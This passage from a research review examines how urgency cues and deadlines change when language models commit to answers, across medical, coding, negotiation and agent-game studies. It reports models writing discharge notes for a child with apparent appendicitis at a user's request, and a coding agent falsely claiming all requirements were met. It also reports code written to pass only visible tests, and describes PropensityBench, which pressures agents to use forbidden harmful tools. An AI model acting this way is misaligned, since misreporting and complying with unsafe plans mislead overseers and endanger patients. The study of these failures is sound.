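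The low-risk criterion is also stricter than the stopping rule. In one low-risk case, a patient described recurring hand tremors with no clear cause. Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Under the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put more emphasis on seeing a healthcare provider and said when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The second reply is clearly better, but a general list of causes with advice to see a doctor does limited harm if the cause is something else. When L is small, the stopping rule often favors answering. For example, if L is 0.25 and the penalty for a delay is 0.5, the threshold is only 0.55. Some of the low-risk replies that counted as premature may therefore have been reasonable.

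The standard prompt probably raised the rates as well, since its request for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" discourages replying with a question. The safety prompt kept this wording but added instructions to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when information was missing. It reduced premature answers by 4 to 8 percentage points, with no sign that models became evasive. When the patient had given enough information, models asked for clarification or recommended urgent care about 3.5% of the time under either prompt.

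In the adversarial requests, the user often asked for something unsafe. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes under both prompts, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same reply. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 warned of the risk but went along with the plan, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Across all 191 requests, the models committed prematurely 78% of the time. But a model that identifies appendicitis and still writes the discharge notes has read the evidence correctly and then complied with the user, which is closer to sycophancy than to settling on an answer too soon.

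The open-ended results also depend on automated judges. The main figures use judgments by GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested and had the lowest rate on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exam figures don't depend on a judge because a program can check whether the model chose an option.

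None of these tests let a model gather more evidence, so they can't show how much waiting would have helped. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) used medical cases in which evidence arrives one step at a time, and marked the earliest step at which the evidence was sufficient to pick the correct diagnosis from ten candidates. Some models submitted a wrong diagnosis before that step. When the models saw the evidence up to that step, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases. This range is a rough estimate of q for cases where the early answer was wrong, and suggests that many of these errors came from stopping too soon rather than from poor medical reasoning.

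*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme example of a model answering too early. At each step, Kimi K2 Thinking could request one piece of information or submit a diagnosis. It immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without ordering any tests. The patient had acute leukemia, which a blood count would have revealed.

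### Answering the first message

Early answers are also common in everyday tasks such as programming and arithmetic. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete, single-message tasks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later messages, so the sensible reply to the first message is to ask a question.

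The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When the models got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The best runs of a task were only somewhat worse than with the original prompt, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

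In the coding and math tasks, conversations in which a model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns scored an average of 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. The other four kinds of task didn't allow this comparison because models mostly attempted an answer in their first reply.

These scores show only a correlation, because the models weren't assigned to answer early or late, and the problems on which a model waits may differ from those it answers early. Laban and colleagues report that every model tended to score higher when its first attempt came later, but there were exceptions. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 66.4 when its first attempt came 60% to 80% of the way through the conversation and 50.2 when it came in the final 20%.

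A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a test of freezing. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived one at a time. In a third condition, the user ended the gradual conversation by restating every piece in a final message, and GPT-4o scored 76.6. The model then had all the information in one message, but its earlier replies were still in the prompt. The remaining gap of about 14 points would fit a model that kept relying on its early attempts. So would the finding that correct programs written over a gradual conversation were 27% longer than those written from a complete request, perhaps because they kept parts of earlier guesses. But the extra text in the prompt might simply have distracted the model. Separating these possibilities would require replacing the earlier attempts with unrelated text of the same length.

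Newer models do only slightly better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A model may answer an unclear question because it missed the ambiguity, or because its decision policy favors responding even when its confidence is low. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) suggests the second explanation for medical diagnosis.

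Su and Cardie tried to measure the two steps separately. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When simply asked to answer, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o requested clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, 4.9%, but it also requested clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions. Most of the models that ever asked for clarification did so even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

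When asked whether the questions were ambiguous, most models recognized the majority of the ambiguous ones but also mislabelled many clear ones. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. For GPT-4, the figures were 15% of the ambiguous questions and 6% of the clear ones. By the formula above, d′ is about 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for GPT-4, so the two models distinguished ambiguous from clear questions about equally well, but GPT-4o used the "ambiguous" label much more often. Without the Wikipedia passages, no model had a d′ above about 0.65.

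The recognition rates therefore overstate the models' ability to recognize ambiguity. Still, GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions in one task and asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them in the other, so how often it raised an ambiguity depended heavily on the prompt's instructions. A baseline of 0.5% is also so low that urgency could hardly reduce it further. These were older models, and a test of urgency would need models and questions with a baseline well above zero.

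A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether it should answer a question at all. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) distinguishes wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to questions that have no proper answer. Wagner measured confidence in five small open models as the probability a model assigned to its own words. Confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but it was about as high for unanswerable questions as for wrong answers to answerable ones.

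The problem was worse with real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Wagner found that a model's confidence was higher for a sound question than for a flawed one 50% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better, at 69% to 73%. The models therefore contained some information about which questions were flawed that their confidence didn't reflect.

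This matters for the stopping rule because p has to include the chance that the question has an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 90% likely to be right if the question is sound, and that the question has a 30% chance of resting on a false assumption. The chance of a right answer is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the model uses 0.9 as p, the rule will seem to allow an answer when time is really short, and the model will answer when it should have asked for clarification or declined.

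Telling a model to look out for false assumptions didn't solve the problem. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the 120 false assumptions in Wagner's test. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones, so it didn't distinguish between them. Wagner then used the classifier to decide when to add the instruction. Llama challenged only 42% of the false assumptions this way, but its challenges to sound questions fell to 14%, and d′ rose from about 0.47 to 0.88.

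## Urgent wording in questions and coding requests

The simplest way to test urgency is to add a hurried sentence to a prompt and change nothing else. Researchers have tried versions of this with exam questions and programming tasks. The added sentence tends to shorten answers to exam questions, but its effect on correctness is small and inconsistent. These experiments reveal little about premature commitment because researchers didn't measure how often a model asked a question or declined to answer.

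### Exam questions from a user in a hurry

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing urgency wording on its own. Six open models answered 2,017 questions from three datasets: OpenbookQA (common-sense science), GSM8K (school math problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions). Each model answered every question five times with an ordinary prompt and five times with one extra sentence, which the researchers drew at random from a list of ten. The list included "This can't wait! I need your answer immediately!!!"

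The extra sentence shortened replies by an average of 10.6% on OpenbookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA. Only one model on one dataset wrote more, and only by 1%. Accuracy on the two easier datasets changed by less than one percentage point for every model. On GPQA, it went up:

| Model | Accuracy without hurry | Accuracy with hurry | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | −1.7% |
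| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | −7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | −6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 33.8% | 38.0% | −0.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 59.5% | 62.4% | −7.5% |

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy rose for five of the six models, but their full results show a rise for all six. They also make the changes look larger by reporting them relative to the starting score. The biggest, reported as 12.2%, is a gain of about 4 percentage points. Each model gave 990 answers per condition to GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, and the three smallest gains amount to two to four extra correct answers. The other three gains, of 3 to 4 points, are harder to dismiss.

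Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency makes models reason more efficiently, with fewer detours where they could go wrong. The table gives this little support. The DeepSeek model gained the most accuracy but hardly shortened its replies, while Qwen2.5 7B cut its replies by 8% and gained almost no accuracy. The urgent sentence may instead have changed how replies ended. The prompt required a final answer in a fixed format, and a reply that ran on without giving one would presumably have been marked wrong. Counting the replies with no readable answer in each condition would test this.

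This experiment can't detect most kinds of premature commitment. All the questions could be answered as written, the required format didn't allow clarifying questions, and the scoring gave no credit for abstaining. A model that had become much more willing to answer would have produced the same results as one that hadn't, because both had to answer every question.

The study could detect only one kind of early commitment, answering after too little reasoning. Models wrote 10% less and got just as many answers right, which is mildly reassuring. But that reduction is small, and the ordinary prompt already asked models to solve the problem "efficiently". Adding the same ten sentences to exam questions with the correct option removed, like those that Handler and colleagues used, would show whether urgent wording makes models more likely to choose an answer when none is correct.

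The accuracy results fit those of *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), which added emotional openings to questions on reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension and social situations. Accuracy mostly changed little, with the clearest changes on the social questions. Stronger emotional wording had little additional effect.

An older study, *Will LLMs Sink or Swim?* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024), found larger effects in one weak model. It told three models that they had 1, 3 or 5 seconds to finish a task. The prompts stated these deadlines, which were not enforced, rather than using urgent wording. Mistral 7B, which solved 32% of the GSM8K problems without a deadline, did clearly worse with one. The paper reports a drop of about 10% but doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points or a share of the original score. Llama 3 70B did slightly better under all three deadlines on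 all four sets of questions.

Mistral's loss was almost the same for all three deadlines (10.3%, 10.5% and 10.5%). If the model had been adjusting to the time available, a one-second deadline should have caused a larger loss than a five-second one. It seems more likely that any mention of a few seconds led to a different kind of reply, perhaps one with less working. Kim and colleagues used only 200 questions from each dataset and ran each pressure prompt once in each of two positions. The models they tested are long out of date, and the better ones were generally less affected, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

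### Coding requests marked "URGENT"

A coding agent has more ways to commit too early than a model answering an exam question. It can leave out a required feature, skip the tests or declare the work finished without rereading the instructions. *Claude Code in a Crunch* (subaud, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a developer's informal test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

In the test, agents wrote three programs: one that shortens web addresses, one that reads tables written in Markdown (a simple text format), and one that limits how often a user can call a service. Each program had six or seven required features. Some agents first read "Take your time. There's no rush. Build it well." Others read that the request was urgent, a customer demo was "tomorrow morning" and the work had to ship that day. A separate agent then reviewed the two versions of each program without knowing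 which instructions had produced which version.

In both rounds, the reviewer found more serious bugs in the urgent version of every program. The most relevant case was a table reader that had to handle cells running over several lines. Such cells could be written in two ways, and the urgent version handled only one, yet the agent reported "All 6 requirements implemented." The agent committed too early, because checking its work against the instructions would have shown that the task wasn't complete.

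The end-of-day deadline gave the agents no reason to skip that check. They had plenty of time, since they estimated that the tasks would take 25 to 45 minutes and finished them in 1 to 12.

But the first test had only six urgent programs, and a larger follow-up by the same developer, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, reproduced the effect on just one of the three tasks. It compared six openings. Besides the original two, there were four meant to remove any sense of urgency, such as describing the job as archived cleanup work or promising that there was "no deadline whatsoever". The plan was to run every opening eight times on each task with Claude Sonnet, plus four times on the table reader with the stronger Claude Opus. An AI reviewer scored the six versions side by side, in random order and without labels. Three of the openings received these average scores out of 10 with Sonnet:

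| Task | "Take your time" | "URGENT" | "No deadline whatsoever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address shortener | 7.39 | 7.42 | 8.25 |
| Table reader | 7.60 | 6.67 | 7.78 |
| Rate limiter | 7.75 | 8.22 | 8.28 |
| All three | 7.59 | 7.44 | 8.09 |

The urgent opening lowered the table reader's score by 0.93 points with Sonnet and 0.94 with Opus. It raised the rate limiter's score by 0.47, although the urgent version had been worse in both rounds of the first test. The developer suggests that hurried agents left out unnecessary complexity and that the reviewer rewarded the simpler code. This could be right, but the developer came up with the explanation after seeing the result.

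Comparing the first and last columns gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance. "Take your time" and "no deadline whatsoever" mean nearly the same thing, but their scores for the address shortener differ by 0.86 points, almost as much as the main effect of urgency on the table reader. With about ten programs per condition, a gap of 0.9 on one task out of three is weak evidence of an effect.

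The comparison also lacks a neutral prompt. The control agents were told to take their time and build the program well, so the gap on the table reader might come from calm wording improving the code rather than urgent wording making it worse. An AI reviewer scored the programs by impression instead of using a fixed set of tests.

The write-up also contradicts its own tables in places. It says that three of the four calming openings beat the control on the table reader with Sonnet, but only one did in the table with the most runs, and none did in another. It also says the control scored lowest on the rate limiter, but the "archived cleanup" opening scored slightly lower. These errors don't invalidate the main comparison, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

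The agents' confidence didn't change with the wording. Every agent rated its own work between 8 and 10 out of 10, however many bugs the reviewer found. If urgency does lower the quality of code, asking agents to rate their work is unlikely to reveal it. The reviewer found the same kinds of bugs under every opening.

In the first test, the developer also added four rules to the urgent prompt, including never to drop a feature and never to skip tests. The address shortener's rating rose from 5.5 in both rounds to 7.75 in one and 8.75 in the other. There was only one such program per round. The rules also listed mistakes to avoid, much as the safety prompts in the medical tests did, so they may help whether or not the user is in a hurry.

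### Coding experiments with hidden tests

In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger experiment on a similar question. They gave five OpenAI models 164 short Python problems and checked each solution against hundreds of hidden tests. Each problem appeared in 27 versions, which combined three answer formats, three descriptions of the model's role and three levels of what the paper calls urgency. The middle level stressed importance and asked for thorough, accurate work, so it conveyed little urgency. The highest level described a production outage and threatened job loss.

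The emergency wording raised the average share of problems solved by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 2.7 for GPT-4o, 1.4 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, compared with no such wording. These averages cover all the formats and roles.

Both GPT-4o models matched or beat their plain-prompt scores with every prompt that combined a format, a role and the emergency wording. The paper's main conclusion is that combining a format, a role and urgency can "degrade" these models' code by 3 to 12 points, but that drop is relative to a prediction made by adding up the gains from each element on its own. For example, GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt. With a JSON format, an expert role and the emergency wording, the prediction was 86.0% and the actual result was 75.6%.

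The gains also warrant caution. The fifth model, o3-mini, solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt but at least 77% with any addition, even one unrelated to programming. A jump that large suggests that the plain prompt caused a technical problem, such as the software failing to extract code from some replies. A milder version of the same problem could explain part of the improvement in the other models.

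Jadhav and colleagues' results make it less likely that urgent wording generally produces worse code. However, they tested older models on self-contained problems that give each function's name and purpose. Like the exam questions, these problems give a model little reason to ask for more information. Each problem also requires only one function, whereas an agent building a program with seven required features has more opportunities to stop early.

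### Demands and threats without a deadline

Two other papers describe their prompts as urgent, although the prompts never mention time. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested eight persuasion styles on five open models, using 1,055 programming problems and 485 repairs to real software. They advise developers to avoid "coercive or urgent language". The prompt behind this advice begins "I am not asking you; you must complete this task". It then tells the model that the user will be watching and threatens "very negative consequences" if the work falls short of the highest standard.

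On the programming problems, this prompt led to slightly fewer correct solutions than a neutral request and to more security warnings from an automatic checker. A second version, in which the user promised to review the work afterward, had similar effects. On the software repairs, the style of persuasion had no detectable effect on correctness or security, though the threatening prompt produced longer code. The choice of model mattered far more than the wording on both sets of tasks.

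This large, careful study of threats had a different result from that of Jadhav and colleagues, whose emergency wording also included a threat. The difference could have many causes, since the models and problems were different too. The study doesn't show how hurry affects models, because a demand for the highest possible standard calls for more care, whereas a user in a hurry usually wants the model to take less time.

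*Demands Are All You Need* (2026) has a similar problem. It defines "imperativeness" as how urgently a prompt is phrased, and measures its effect on hedging (expressions of uncertainty such as "perhaps" and "it depends"). Three small commercial models answered three versions of 100 questions, half factual and half matters of opinion. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini scored the 900 replies from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (avoids committing).

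On matters of opinion, the average hedging score was 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats, 1.59 when it asked the plain question and 0.43 when it forbade caveats. The paper's headline effect compares the first with the last, so it combines the effect of inviting caveats with the effect of forbidding them. Forbidding caveats lowered the score by 1.16 points compared with the plain question. Answers to factual questions had almost no hedging to remove, scoring 0.07 with the plain wording and 0 when the prompt forbade caveats.

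One would expect a large drop from models that follow instructions. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that eating meat isn't ethical, then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading."

Less hedging also doesn't necessarily mean more commitment. When asked for the best programming language for beginners, the models recommended Python under all three wordings, and only the expressed confidence changed. The reply to the invitation began with the caveat that the choice depends on the learner's goals, while the reply to the demand was just that Python is best. *Demands Are All You Need* didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the lost caveats were useful.

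Telling a model not to ask questions is different from telling it to hurry, as the shop owner's request shows. If the owner writes "Just give me the script, no questions", a model that asks which field identifies a customer is disobeying, so one that stops asking may only be following orders. If the owner writes "I need this in five minutes", the model can still ask, and a ten-second question may save the owner from a wrong script. A model that stops asking in this case has inferred what the owner wants, and may be wrong.

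Some prompts combine urgency with permission to cut corners. In *Under Pressure* (2026), small models worked on coding tasks with constraints they couldn't always satisfy honestly. The "urgency" message says that a system is down and asks for "something that works on the visible inputs". The calm message asks for the "most truthful, general" answer. A model that writes code to pass only the visible tests after the urgency message has done what the user asked, so a difference between the two conditions wouldn't show that urgency caused the shortcut.

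The wordings in these studies combine several different cues:

| Study | Cue about time | What else the wording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | User in a hurry | Usually a request for a quick reply |
| *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* | Demo tomorrow morning | Little else, but the control asks for care |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Production outage | Threat of losing a job |
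| *Under Pressure* | System down, users affected | Permission to satisfy only the visible tests |
| Deaconu and colleagues | None | Demand, observation, threat, high standard |
| *Demands Are All You Need* | None | Ban on qualifiers |

A cleaner test of hurry would mention only the user's circumstances, such as "My train leaves in five minutes."

Distress often accompanies hurry. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* measured how strongly models endorsed the user's plan in 324 conversations about risky personal decisions. The average score was 18.6 out of 100 when the message was neutral and 31.5 when the user was distressed. A frantic message about a deadline may therefore change a model's reply because the user sounds upset, even if the deadline itself has no effect.

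### Urgent symptoms and hurried patients

A production outage is also an emergency however calmly someone reports it. In medical questions, it is easier to separate the seriousness of the problem from the hurry of the person asking. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin studied seriousness in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), using 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. A physician and a psychologist rated the urgency of the symptoms as low in 77 questions, intermediate in 110 and high in 40.

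GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 answered every question in July 2025. GPT-4o scored the replies on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a medical professional. All four models gave stronger referrals when the symptoms were more serious. Of the 160 replies to high-urgency questions, 4 lacked a clear recommendation to see a professional. Of the 308 replies to low-urgency questions, 15 advised seeking help urgently.

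Referring a patient to a doctor is a form of escalation, so replies about serious symptoms were more cautious on this measure. This agrees with the lower rate of premature answers that Handler and colleagues found on urgent cases. But the scale recorded only the strongest referral in each reply, and Reis and colleagues didn't assess whether the medical advice was accurate. A reply that confidently named the wrong disease and then recommended an emergency department would have received the top score. GPT-4o also scored every model's replies, including its own, although its agreement with two physicians was moderate to substantial.

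The Charité researchers didn't vary how rushed the patients were. If serious symptoms and hurry have opposite effects, a message that combines them could hide both effects. For example, if a patient reports chest pain and writes "I only have a minute," the model might refer the patient to a doctor because of the pain and ask fewer questions because of the hurry.

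## Deadlines in negotiations and agent tasks

In the exam and coding experiments, models faced no consequences for taking too long. When a time limit is enforced, waiting can do as much harm as guessing, so researchers have to check whether models commit too late as well as too early. The negotiation experiment by Sehgal and colleagues is the most complete test of this kind, and its agents failed to reach a deal in most negotiations.

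### Negotiating against a clock

Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date, location and vacation, and each had a private table of points for every option. Some issues allowed good trades. For example, ten days of vacation raised the candidate's score by 4,000 points and reduced the manager's by only 1,200. Each side also had an outside option worth 4,500 points, which was another applicant for the manager and another job for the candidate. On each turn, an agent sent a message with a proposal, accepted the other side's proposal or took its outside option.

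Each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute, so 100 words took 40 seconds. All agents knew this rule and the total time, but had no clock. In the countdown condition, a note such as "137 seconds left" came with each message from the other side. The main results are for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations per limit and condition:

| Time limit | Deals when agents saw only the total time | Deals with a countdown |
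|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a set time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, more than the five turns that were almost always enough under a turn limit. So the agents didn't fail under time limits because they were bad at negotiating or had too few turns. But a turn limit also changes the task, since an agent can count turns and a long message counts the same as a short one.

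Even with the countdown, agents were more likely to accept better offers. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient roughly doubled the odds of acceptance. For an offer of a given value and time limit, the countdown multiplied those odds by about six.

The countdown's effect varied across the other models. It raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72% and GPT-5 mini's from 12% to 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached one about 31% of the time in both. Only five of ten comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

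### A line that said "act with urgency"

In a third condition, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the line "Deadline approaching--act with urgency", which came with every message from the other side. The line produced more deals than the countdown, although the difference was clearest at 360 seconds. It contained no information about the time left, and it first appeared after a single message, when most of the time remained.

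This is the best evidence so far that an urgent phrase can change when a model commits. But the phrase also told agents to act, so some of the effect may come from models following an instruction. It also appeared only in negotiations with a real limit.

In May 2026, the researchers tested two other explanations for the countdown's benefit. Perhaps agents lost sight of a deadline that they saw only once, so one new condition repeated the total time at every turn. Or perhaps they never tried to keep track of time, so another told them to add up the words so far, convert them to seconds and subtract the result from the total. The researchers ran each test in a separate batch with its own comparison groups. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal:

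| Model | Total stated once → repeated → countdown | Total stated once → own estimate → countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 → 47 → 68 | 43 → 56 → 70 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 → 7 → 23 | 2 → 36 → 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 → 16 → 28 | 16 → 14 → 35 |

Repeating the total time helped much less than the countdown, so constant mention of a deadline can't explain most of the countdown's effect. Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but it didn't help GPT-5 mini. In a version without the speaking delay, GPT-5 mini reached deals in 95% to 98% of ordinary negotiations but in only 21% to 60% of those where it had to estimate the time, so the instruction itself seems to have hurt its performance.

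No single account of "time pressure" fits all of these results. Depending on the wording and model chosen, a researcher who tested only one of each could have concluded that reminders help, have no effect or do harm.

### Were the deals premature?

Agents under pressure became several times more likely to accept an offer. This may be a reasonable response rather than seizing, because delay could destroy the deal, and the stopping rule described earlier lowers the threshold for accepting when delay is harmful.

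The payoff tables show how much was at stake. The last offers made by GPT-5.1-chat-latest were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together. If they failed to agree, they could get at most 9,000 between them from their outside options. Choosing the best option for the pair on every issue gives 23,800, so further bargaining could add at most 4,300 points and risked losing at least 10,500. Even if it were certain to find the best possible deal, it would be worthwhile for the pair only if their chance of still agreeing in time was above

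(19,500 − 9,000) / (23,800 − 9,000) ≈ 71%.

Without a countdown, the two negotiators agreed 4% of the time. The average joint value of their offers fell from about 20,100 for the first to 19,500 for the last, so continued bargaining wasn't producing better trades. For the pair, the usual mistake was therefore holding out too long.

The countdown barely changed the value of the last offers, which averaged 19,476 points without it and 19,454 with it. Discussions were also about as long, at around 630 words in both conditions. With the countdown, the agents exchanged slightly more messages (7.3 on average instead of 6.7) but made each one shorter.

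These figures don't entirely rule out bad decisions. They measure offers, including the many that nobody accepted, rather than signed deals. They also add the two sides together, so the joint total could be good even if one side gave away too much.

Qwen3-8B without reasoning is the most worrying case. Its last offers averaged 9,108 points without the countdown and 6,457 with it, though the deal rate hardly changed. The lower figure is less than the two outside options combined. The values varied so widely that many of these offers may have been incomplete proposals that scored few points. Even so, the countdown may have made this model bargain worse without helping it reach a deal.

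The experiment shows that urgency cues can change commitment, but not that agents committed too early. Researchers could test this by adding the "act with urgency" line when agents have plenty of time and would get a better offer by waiting. The version without the speaking delay comes close to these conditions, since agents given two minutes or more almost always reached a deal, with or without a countdown. If adding the line there led agents to accept worse deals, it would be making them commit too early.

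### When thinking uses up the time

The speaking-rate rule didn't count reasoning tokens, but slow reasoning still used real time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message and sent only 2.5 messages per negotiation. It reached a deal in 1% of negotiations without a countdown and 3% with one.

Wang and colleagues made this trade-off explicit in a game called BombRush. A model moves one square at a time on an 8-by-8 grid with walls, using a signal that gives the distance and direction of a hidden bomb. It has 300 seconds, and every token of reasoning uses some of them. In an untimed version, the target is treasure instead. In a harder version, the bomb moves and the signal is no longer continuous, so the model must sometimes choose between moving and using a turn to locate the bomb again. Each model played each version 100 times:

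| Model | Found treasure, no limit | Found bomb in 300 seconds | Found moving bomb in 300 seconds | Ran out of time, moving bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 89% | 73% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 85% | 66% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 67% | 78% | 74% | 24% |
| QwQ 32B | 97% | 96% | 90% | 10% |

With a stationary bomb, the time limit rarely mattered. Successful games ended with, on average, more than half the time left, and most of the differences from the untimed version were small enough to be due to chance. When the bomb moved, running out of time became the main cause of failure.

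All four models wrote more reasoning per move with a time limit than without one. Llama, for example, went from 238 tokens to 287. Within a game, Llama and QwQ wrote less as time ran down, while Qwen, which was already brief, hardly changed. The drop within games fits the shorter replies that Wang and colleagues got from hurried exam questions, but the increase per move shows that a time limit can also make a task harder and lead to more thinking overall.

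QwQ's long reasoning produced the best results, but this depended on how the researchers set the clock. They converted tokens to seconds at a different rate for each model, so that a typical move took roughly 10 seconds however much the model usually wrote. QwQ wrote about 2,600 tokens per move. At Llama's rate of 0.042 seconds per token, each of those moves would have taken about 110 seconds, and QwQ would have had time for only two full moves before the bomb went off, instead of the 7.5 it averaged.

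The moving-bomb version resembles the shop owner's case, because checking the bomb's position again takes time, but moving without checking may waste the move. However, the researchers measured success, steps, tokens and time left. A test of premature commitment would also count how often models checked the bomb's position when they had plenty of time and when they had little.

### Late answers that were worth more

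Barazandeh and colleagues measured how much a short deadline reduces the benefit of thinking before answering. In their simulated laboratory, accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 and rejecting a sample earned nothing, with a tiny deduction in every case. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, either answered directly or thought first. With 60 seconds available, thinking first earned 0.123 points more per decision than answering directly. With 2.1 seconds, it earned only 0.005 more, because 99% of the direct answers arrived in time but only 55% of the answers that followed thinking did.

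The loss was larger than the share of late answers would suggest, because late answers were worth more. In the study that scored 60-second answers against shorter limits, the average thinking answer was worth 0.16 points more than rejecting the sample, and 45% of the answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. If late and on-time answers had been worth the same, the gain would have been 0.073 points, but it was 0.023. Late answers were worth 0.251 points on average, and on-time answers 0.051.

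Almost all of the timely answers (96%) involved no thinking, even though the model was in its thinking mode. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline. The model may have thought longest about the cases where a good decision mattered most, so the thinking didn't necessarily create all of this extra value.

The best model depends on the time limit. In a comparison that gave more weight to difficult decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.454 per decision when all its answers counted, but only 0.047 when answers had to arrive within 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, answering without thinking first, scored 0.284 within that limit. Answering after little thought isn't premature if more thinking would miss the deadline.

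Telling models about the deadline made much less difference than enforcing it. The researchers compared prompts that stated the real, shorter deadline with prompts that allowed 60 seconds, using Haiku in thinking mode and Opus. The models' earnings changed by an estimated 0.02 points per decision at most, although effects of up to about 0.05 remained possible. The models don't seem to have sped up usefully when told the deadline.

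In another experiment, a model was too slow to commit. The timing of an answer did not affect its score, but the laboratory's schedule left no time for another measurement, and the prompt gave enough information to work this out. Haiku without thinking still often asked to continue when it should have accepted the sample. These requests caused 0.189 of the 0.268 points it lost on average compared with the best possible decisions. Thinking helped the model recognize that it had to decide, and reduced the loss from these requests to 0.043 points.

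### Pressure to use a forbidden tool

Other researchers have used deadlines to test whether agents break safety rules. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) put agents in 979 simulated situations involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. Each agent had a permitted tool and a forbidden one that would do the same job. The instructions described the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule.

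If the agent didn't break the rule, it received up to twelve increasingly forceful messages. The researchers ran every situation with six kinds of pressure, one of which was time. They divided time pressure into five components and wrote eleven levels for each, numbered 0 to 10. Level 0 means no pressure and level 10 means a catastrophe, and the messages used only levels 1 to 9:

| Component of "time" | Level 1 | Level 9 |
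|---|---|---|
| Deadline | More than six months away | Less than an hour away |
| Operational loss from delay | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Urgency | Ordinary request | Emergency protocol |
| Resources offered | 105% of normal | Over 2,000% of normal |
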